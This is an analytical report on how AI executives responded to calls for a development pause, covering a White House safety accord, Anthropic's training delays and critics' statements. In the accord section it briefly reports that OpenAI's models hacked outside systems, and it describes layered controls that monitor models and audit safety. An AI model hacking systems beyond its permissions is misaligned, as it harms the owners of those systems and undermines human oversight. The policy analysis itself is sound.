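Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, dissented, and Nadella gave a qualified answer. Nvidia makes most of the chips that developers use to train AI, so it has an obvious interest in how much compute they buy, though Huang may also simply think that the danger is small. Zuckerberg disagreed with some of his own senior researchers. Zhao signed the July statement, as did Dawn Song, a Meta vice-president for AI research, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk.

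David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, made the more specific accusation of *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests instead of the public's. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing it by frightening people. Amodei's September essay gives the charge some support, because it says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down by the same proportion, the leaders stay in the lead, and a newcomer that would have overtaken them might not be allowed to.

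Yet the details don't fit the accusation well. Amodei wanted governments to impose evaluators on frontier companies, which can easily afford them, not on small ones. He also accepted evaluators at Anthropic before any rival had to, whereas a company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have waited for the law. The accusation would be much stronger against a speed limit that applied to companies still catching up, so whether he supported letting them catch up would be a good test of his motives.

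Trump was dismissive, blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His reaction mattered more than any executive's because the second and third steps depended on his government.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord is about frontier AI models in general, not AI that greatly outperforms humans. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

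*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed in place of Altman, who was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day, so Altman's absence doesn't suggest he disagreed. Pichai and Zuckerberg are not known to have signed any of the three documents of 2023 and 2025. They could sign this one without accepting that AI might cause human extinction or that anyone should slow down.

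Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
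2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and accepted that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense.

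The accord does not limit the pace of AI development. It sets no threshold above which a company must stop or slow down, and no limit on compute or on the use of AI in AI research. The closest it comes to such a limit is the duty to fix problems that the controls reveal during training. A strict board committee could decide that a fix required holding a model back, but a lax one could let training continue while engineers worked on the problem, and both would have complied.

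The accord would not have changed much at the companies either. In *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, Deutscher (2026) noted that they had already adopted several of the measures. Deutscher added that such safeguards do not always work, as the Hugging Face breach had shown.

The last two layers may be more useful. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that is right, another internal team might not have helped, because executives could have ignored it too. They would find it harder to ignore an auditor who reports to independent directors.

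Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the similarity is limited. An outside auditor can satisfy the third layer by assessing a company's controls from time to time, whereas an embedded evaluator stays inside the company and can see what it is training now. Only someone with that access could easily check a promise to slow down.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. It created no new legal requirements, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no penalty. According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Sacks's description is fair but incomplete. The July statement had asked the government for help because its signers thought companies could not solve the problem by each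 taking responsibility for itself, yet the accord gave that task back to the companies.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the first and usually longest stage of a training run, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident or credible fear of one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

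He wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a company accepting a delay that its competitors did not share. The common claim that no company can slow down alone looks exaggerated, since Anthropic evidently could manage a short delay. It did so even though it had listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks earlier and had new investors to answer to.

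Anthropic's six-week delay probably did little to postpone the danger. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though they thought the model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep finding better methods during those weeks, and the delayed run will benefit from them.

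These figures are consistent with Amodei's, because a company can lose a lot of business through a delay that gives the world very little extra time. The six weeks could still have been useful. Better protection against theft is valuable even if the next model arrives almost as soon as it would have otherwise, since a stolen model could end up with a developer who has no safeguards. Lifland's group favours a real pause, and its estimate depends on a forecasting model that nobody can check yet. But even if the true figure were five times as high, the delay would postpone the danger by only about two weeks.

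Amodei also announced an experiment that may matter more. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic continued this as AI research became automated, it would delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

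So a two-week wait could gain several times as much time as the six-week delay to pretraining. The wait applies to every generation of models, and each generation helps to build the next, so the lost days add up. It also directly slows recursive self-improvement, which the pretraining delay barely affects. Its weakness is that Anthropic called it an experiment and can end it at any time.

Amodei proposed that the law require much longer waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. This is the first proposal in this report in which the head of a frontier company gives a specific figure for slowing development. Lifland's group welcomed the idea but wanted a longer wait. It estimates that Amodei's proposal would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months, assuming the requirement began in January 2027 and covered every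 improvement to a model.

He also wanted the government to be able to block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This power would be stronger in one way than the moratorium in the pause letter, because it would be permanent and would not depend on the labs first failing to agree. But it would apply case by case, so it would slow development only if the regulator objected to a model.

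The dispute between Altman and the pause letter's signatories came up again here. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, while Lifland would limit how much compute companies may use for AI research. Lifland thinks the science of assessing risk is still too poor to avoid contested judgements about which models to block. He still supports giving the government the power to block models, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less. A compute limit avoids some of those arguments, as it would have in 2023, but it may restrain harmless research.

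Congress has not passed any of this. What the companies had actually accepted by the end of November was much less, as a comparison with the main terms of the pause letter makes clear:

| | Verifiable? | All key actors? | Fixed halt? | Government backstop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Demanded, but no method given | Demanded, but not named | At least six months | Moratorium if the labs did not act quickly |
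| Anthropic's new policy, February 2026 | Its leaders judge whether to delay | Anthropic only | No; it dropped its promise to pause | None |
| July statement | Asks for tools that could make it so | Yes, through an international effort | No | US government asked to support the tools, not to impose a limit |
| Amodei's September plan | Yes, through embedded evaluators | Anthropic first, then other democracies' companies, then the world | No | Governments asked to require evaluators and support limits |
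| White House accord | Auditors check safety controls, not speed | Six American companies | No | None, though laws might follow |
| Anthropic's November delay | Evaluators inside the company could check it | Anthropic only | At least six weeks, for one training run | None; Amodei separately proposed a law |

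## Whether fearing extinction and refusing a halt are consistent

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement two months after the pause letter reached the press, but none of them used it to call for a pause. People who want AI development to stop often treat this as a sign of bad faith. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), wrote in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that AI company leaders regularly acknowledge a sizable chance that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He wrote that their excuse is that they cannot stop AI development but can "race more safely than the competition".

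Written out as an argument, the charge of inconsistency has four steps:

1. The three men signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
2. Anyone who thinks something should be a global priority must accept costly measures to achieve it.
3. They refused the costly measure on offer, which was a pause.
4. So they did not mean what they signed.

Step 1 is true, but the extinction statement contains no probability. Someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it sincerely, since 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million, and still think a pause was not worthwhile. Amodei, however, said on the Logan Bartlett podcast in October 2023 that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation was 10 to 25 per cent, which is better evidence of fear than his signature. He has sounded calmer since. In September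 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, the closest he came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

Step 3 is roughly right, although only Altman publicly criticised the letter at the time. The argument fails at step 2, because someone who thinks something is a priority has to accept some sacrifices for it, but not every measure proposed. During the Cold War, supporters of disarmament and supporters of deterrence both feared nuclear war, and each side thought the other's policy made it more likely. An executive who expects a pause to fail or backfire can refuse it and still fear extinction without formal contradiction.

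Still, the signers accepted a comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and governments have responded to both dangers with halts. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, but in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that might make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause three years later, once it had a procedure for reviewing such experiments. An executive who ranks AI with these dangers can reject a particular halt, but should then propose an equally serious alternative.

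### What they offered instead in 2023

When Altman signed the statement on extinction risk in May 2023, he had already proposed alternatives to a pause. Two weeks earlier he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency. On 22 May he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. On paper, this is at least as substantial as a six-month pause, because the authority would be permanent.

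But the proposal required nothing of OpenAI until governments acted, and Altman was less welcoming when the European Union was about to act. On 24 May he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. By 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be disastrous, so he had given up his own alternative within about two years.

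Amodei's alternative was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the only one of the three men's proposals that took effect without a government. In it, Anthropic promised to stop even if others did not, which went further in one respect than the pause letter's call for everyone to stop together. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. In October 2023, Hassabis suggested starting with a much lighter measure than a halt, an international panel of scientists that would write reports, like the one on climate change. He said the world might later need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

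The charge of inconsistency is therefore weak when applied to Altman's and Amodei's 2023 statements. It became stronger later, when each withdrew his most important offer, though Amodei has partly made up for this by asking for a law that would let the government block a training run.

Soares sets a higher standard than having an alternative. He is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to build it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has a greater responsibility to do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that seem to make it necessary. In 2023 that would have included a conditional promise to stop, which none of the three seems to have made. This standard is demanding but fair for people who say they would stop if they could.

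### Rival explanations

The most charitable explanation of the two answers is that the executives are afraid but caught in a collective-action problem. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. A collective-action problem explains why executives would refuse to stop alone, but not why they would fail to propose that companies stop together.

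An executive may also believe that others will build the technology anyway and that his own company is the safest one to build it. Amodei defended this view at length in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Amodei called the company's strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible and so raises the standard for the whole industry. He said this works far better if Anthropic is at the frontier. Calvin's criticisms had included Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which states the same idea more bluntly.

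Whether this belief justifies racing depends on how much the race adds to the danger. Suppose a careless lab's system has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful lab's has 10 per cent. If the careful lab drops out, the risk is 20 per cent. If it stays and wins half the time, the average risk is 15 per cent. But if the rivalry makes both labs rush and adds six percentage points to each risk, the average rises to 21 per cent, and the careful lab has made things slightly worse by taking part. The break-even point in this example is five percentage points. Nobody knows whether the real race adds more risk than a careful lab removes by taking part.

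Even if Amodei is sincere about this, that is only partly reassuring, because someone who thinks the world is safer when his company wins can justify almost anything that helps it win. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively, and even to challenge the US government.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) inferred a more specific plan from the company's conduct: race to the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead doing alignment research. If that is the plan, Anthropic can consistently fear extinction and refuse an early pause, because it intends to pause later. But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then, while Amodei hoped to gain a year or two.

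Others think the warnings serve the companies, because talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and may bring regulation that only large companies can afford. In October 2023 Yann LeCun of Meta accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. Meta was then letting anyone download its models, so it had its own reasons to fear strict rules. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in 2026 that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She also thought it had concentrated on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm its technology could already do.

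Altman and Amodei both expressed worry about AI years before they had chatbots to sell, so neither can have invented his worry to publicize them. Altman warned about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI and years before the company had anything to sell. Amodei co-wrote a widely read paper on accidents in AI systems in 2016, when he was a researcher at Google. Publicity may still influence how often the companies mention the worry and which laws they support.

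Finally, a company head can sincerely fear extinction and still give in to commercial pressure. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020 partly over a similar complaint, that it was putting commercialisation and speed ahead of safety, according to a news report on ArcaMax. The same news report described Anthropic's decision to weaken its own policy as another case of early intentions conflicting with the need to make money and beat the competition.

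Commercial pressure can lead a chief executive to refuse a halt without changing what he believes. If he gave up the race, he would lose investors and staff, and the board might replace him with someone less worried. This is one reason why a refusal is weak evidence about the person who makes it.

### How little a refusal reveals

An illustrative calculation shows the size of the effect. It starts at even odds that an executive is *worried*, meaning that he thinks the risk of extinction from AI is high. Each action he takes is evidence, and it multiplies the odds by the chance that a worried executive would take that action, divided by the chance that an unworried one would.

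Suppose that a worried executive would sign the extinction statement 80 per cent of the time and an unworried one 30 per cent. A signature then multiplies the odds by 80/30, or about 2.7, and odds of 2.7 to 1 are a probability of 73 per cent. The effect of a refusal depends on what the executive refuses:

| What the executive does | Chance if worried | Chance if not worried | Probability that he is worried |
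|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| Signs the extinction statement | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Signs, then refuses a pause that almost anyone in his job would refuse | 95% | 99% | 72% |
| Signs, then refuses a joint pause that a worried executive would often accept | 50% | 95% | 58% |

Refusing the first kind of pause lowers the probability by only one percentage point, because nearly everyone refuses it, while refusing the second kind lowers it by 15 points. The pause letter had features of both. It called for a joint and verifiable halt but came with no inspector and no promise from any other lab, so refusing it probably lowered the probability by closer to one point than 15.

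The result is more sensitive to the assumption about signing. Someone who thinks the extinction statement was free publicity might assume that an unworried executive would sign it 60 per cent of the time. The signature then raises the probability only to 57 per cent, and refusing the first kind of pause lowers it to 56 per cent. But Zuckerberg, Pichai and Nadella are not among the known signers, and their companies do not seem to have suffered for it, so an unworried executive could easily have chosen not to sign.

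Accepting a pause can be much more informative than refusing one. Using the figures in the table's last row, there is a 96 per cent chance that an executive who signed the statement and then accepted a joint pause is worried. This holds only if accepting commits the executive to something. When Hassabis said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if everyone joined, he was unlikely to have to do so. If 70 per cent of worried executives and 50 per cent of unworried ones would say the same, his answer raises the probability that he is worried only from 73 to 79 per cent.

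### What would tell the explanations apart

The calculation separates worried executives from unworried ones, but three of the four explanations allow the executive to be worried. They differ more in what he would do if his circumstances changed:

| Explanation | Offered a joint halt with inspectors | Asked to back a strict law that binds his own company | Given a comfortable lead |
|---|---|---|---|
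| Fear and a collective-action problem | Accepts | Backs it | Slows down |
| Belief that his company is the safest builder | Accepts if his company stays in front | Backs it if his company stays in front | Spends the lead on safety work near the danger point |
| Publicity or regulatory capture | Finds fault with the terms | Backs it only if it hurts smaller rivals more | Extends the lead |
| Commercial pressure | Accepts if every competitor is covered | Backs it until it threatens revenue | Sells more and raises more money |

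No one has offered the companies a joint halt with working inspections, so no executive has faced the first test. They have faced the second a few times, over legislation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the 2024 California safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes that would have limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and then concluded that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm. Anthropic's response fits nearly every row of the table, since a company could want those changes out of self-interest or because it thought the original rules were clumsy.

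In autumn 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. According to Calvin, it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a company's models. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. A bill is better evidence of what a company wants than an essay is, because a court would have to apply its text. The draft suggests that Anthropic wanted regulation that would rarely stop it. At the end of November, Amodei publicly asked for the government to have the power to block training, so either his position had changed or the draft had not reflected it.

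The third test has hardly begun. Anthropic gave up a small part of its lead when it delayed training for six weeks, and if CA23's reading is right, it will pause for much longer later. If Anthropic reaches the limit of what it can control and continues because a competitor is three weeks behind, its belief that it is the safest builder will have made little difference to what it built.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

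On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists in publishing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the center's extinction statement three and a half years earlier. The center and its co-signers wrote that his company warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". They also accused Anthropic of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

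*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatories by 24 November. The signatories include people behind each of the 2023 documents: Dan Hendrycks and David Krueger, who first proposed the extinction statement, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who worked with Amodei on debate in 2018, also signed.

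So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," Hendrycks said, as quoted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). That breadth is impressive, but it limits what the signatures mean, much as it did in 2023. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence and someone who wants no regulation at all can both object to "self-serving regulation", for opposite reasons.

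Constantin reported the center's complaint that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. This is a stronger charge of inconsistency than the argument about the pause letter, because it concerns what Anthropic is doing rather than what its chief executive declined to sign. A company that feared this technology and felt trapped in a race might build it reluctantly, but it would have less reason to use it as a selling point. Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). That warning is weak evidence of fear, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

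The signers wrote in their preamble that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and that they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as an AI safety company. They do not claim that it is less careful than its competitors. Hendrycks has also advised xAI, one of those competitors. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler went further than the statement, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". That need not mean Anthropic is the most careless, since the leading company is the most likely to build the dangerous system first.

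Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement by name. The closest it came was a spokesperson's comment to Nolan for an article about the company's critics. Like Amodei, the spokesperson spoke of a race to the top, saying Anthropic had wanted to show that a careful developer can also do well in the market, and to get its competitors to compete with it on safety. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about branding, because a company can hardly compete on safety without advertising it, but it does not address the weakened pledges or the race to recursive self-improvement.

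Amodei had given a fuller defence in his October reply to Calvin. He listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said were good for safety and costly to its business, including strict filters against help with biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was politically unpopular. He said these far outweighed Calvin's examples of the opposite. Mowshowitz agreed that they had cost the company a lot, but thought that in several cases other considerations had left it little choice.

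The list is good evidence that publicity isn't the main explanation, since a company that only wanted a reputation for safety could have earned one with smaller sacrifices. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is trapped in a race it would like to leave, because none of the items required it to give up its place at the front. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies even helps it stay there.

Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the dropped promise to pause. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled some of Calvin's other examples better, including the draft bill. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. That answers the charge of hypocrisy about pacing, but Anthropic had warned in June about recursive self-improvement, which heavy spending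 to speed up AI research brings closer. He defended dropping the promise to pause by saying the company needed flexibility, but outsiders had valued the promise because it was supposed to hold even when stopping became expensive.
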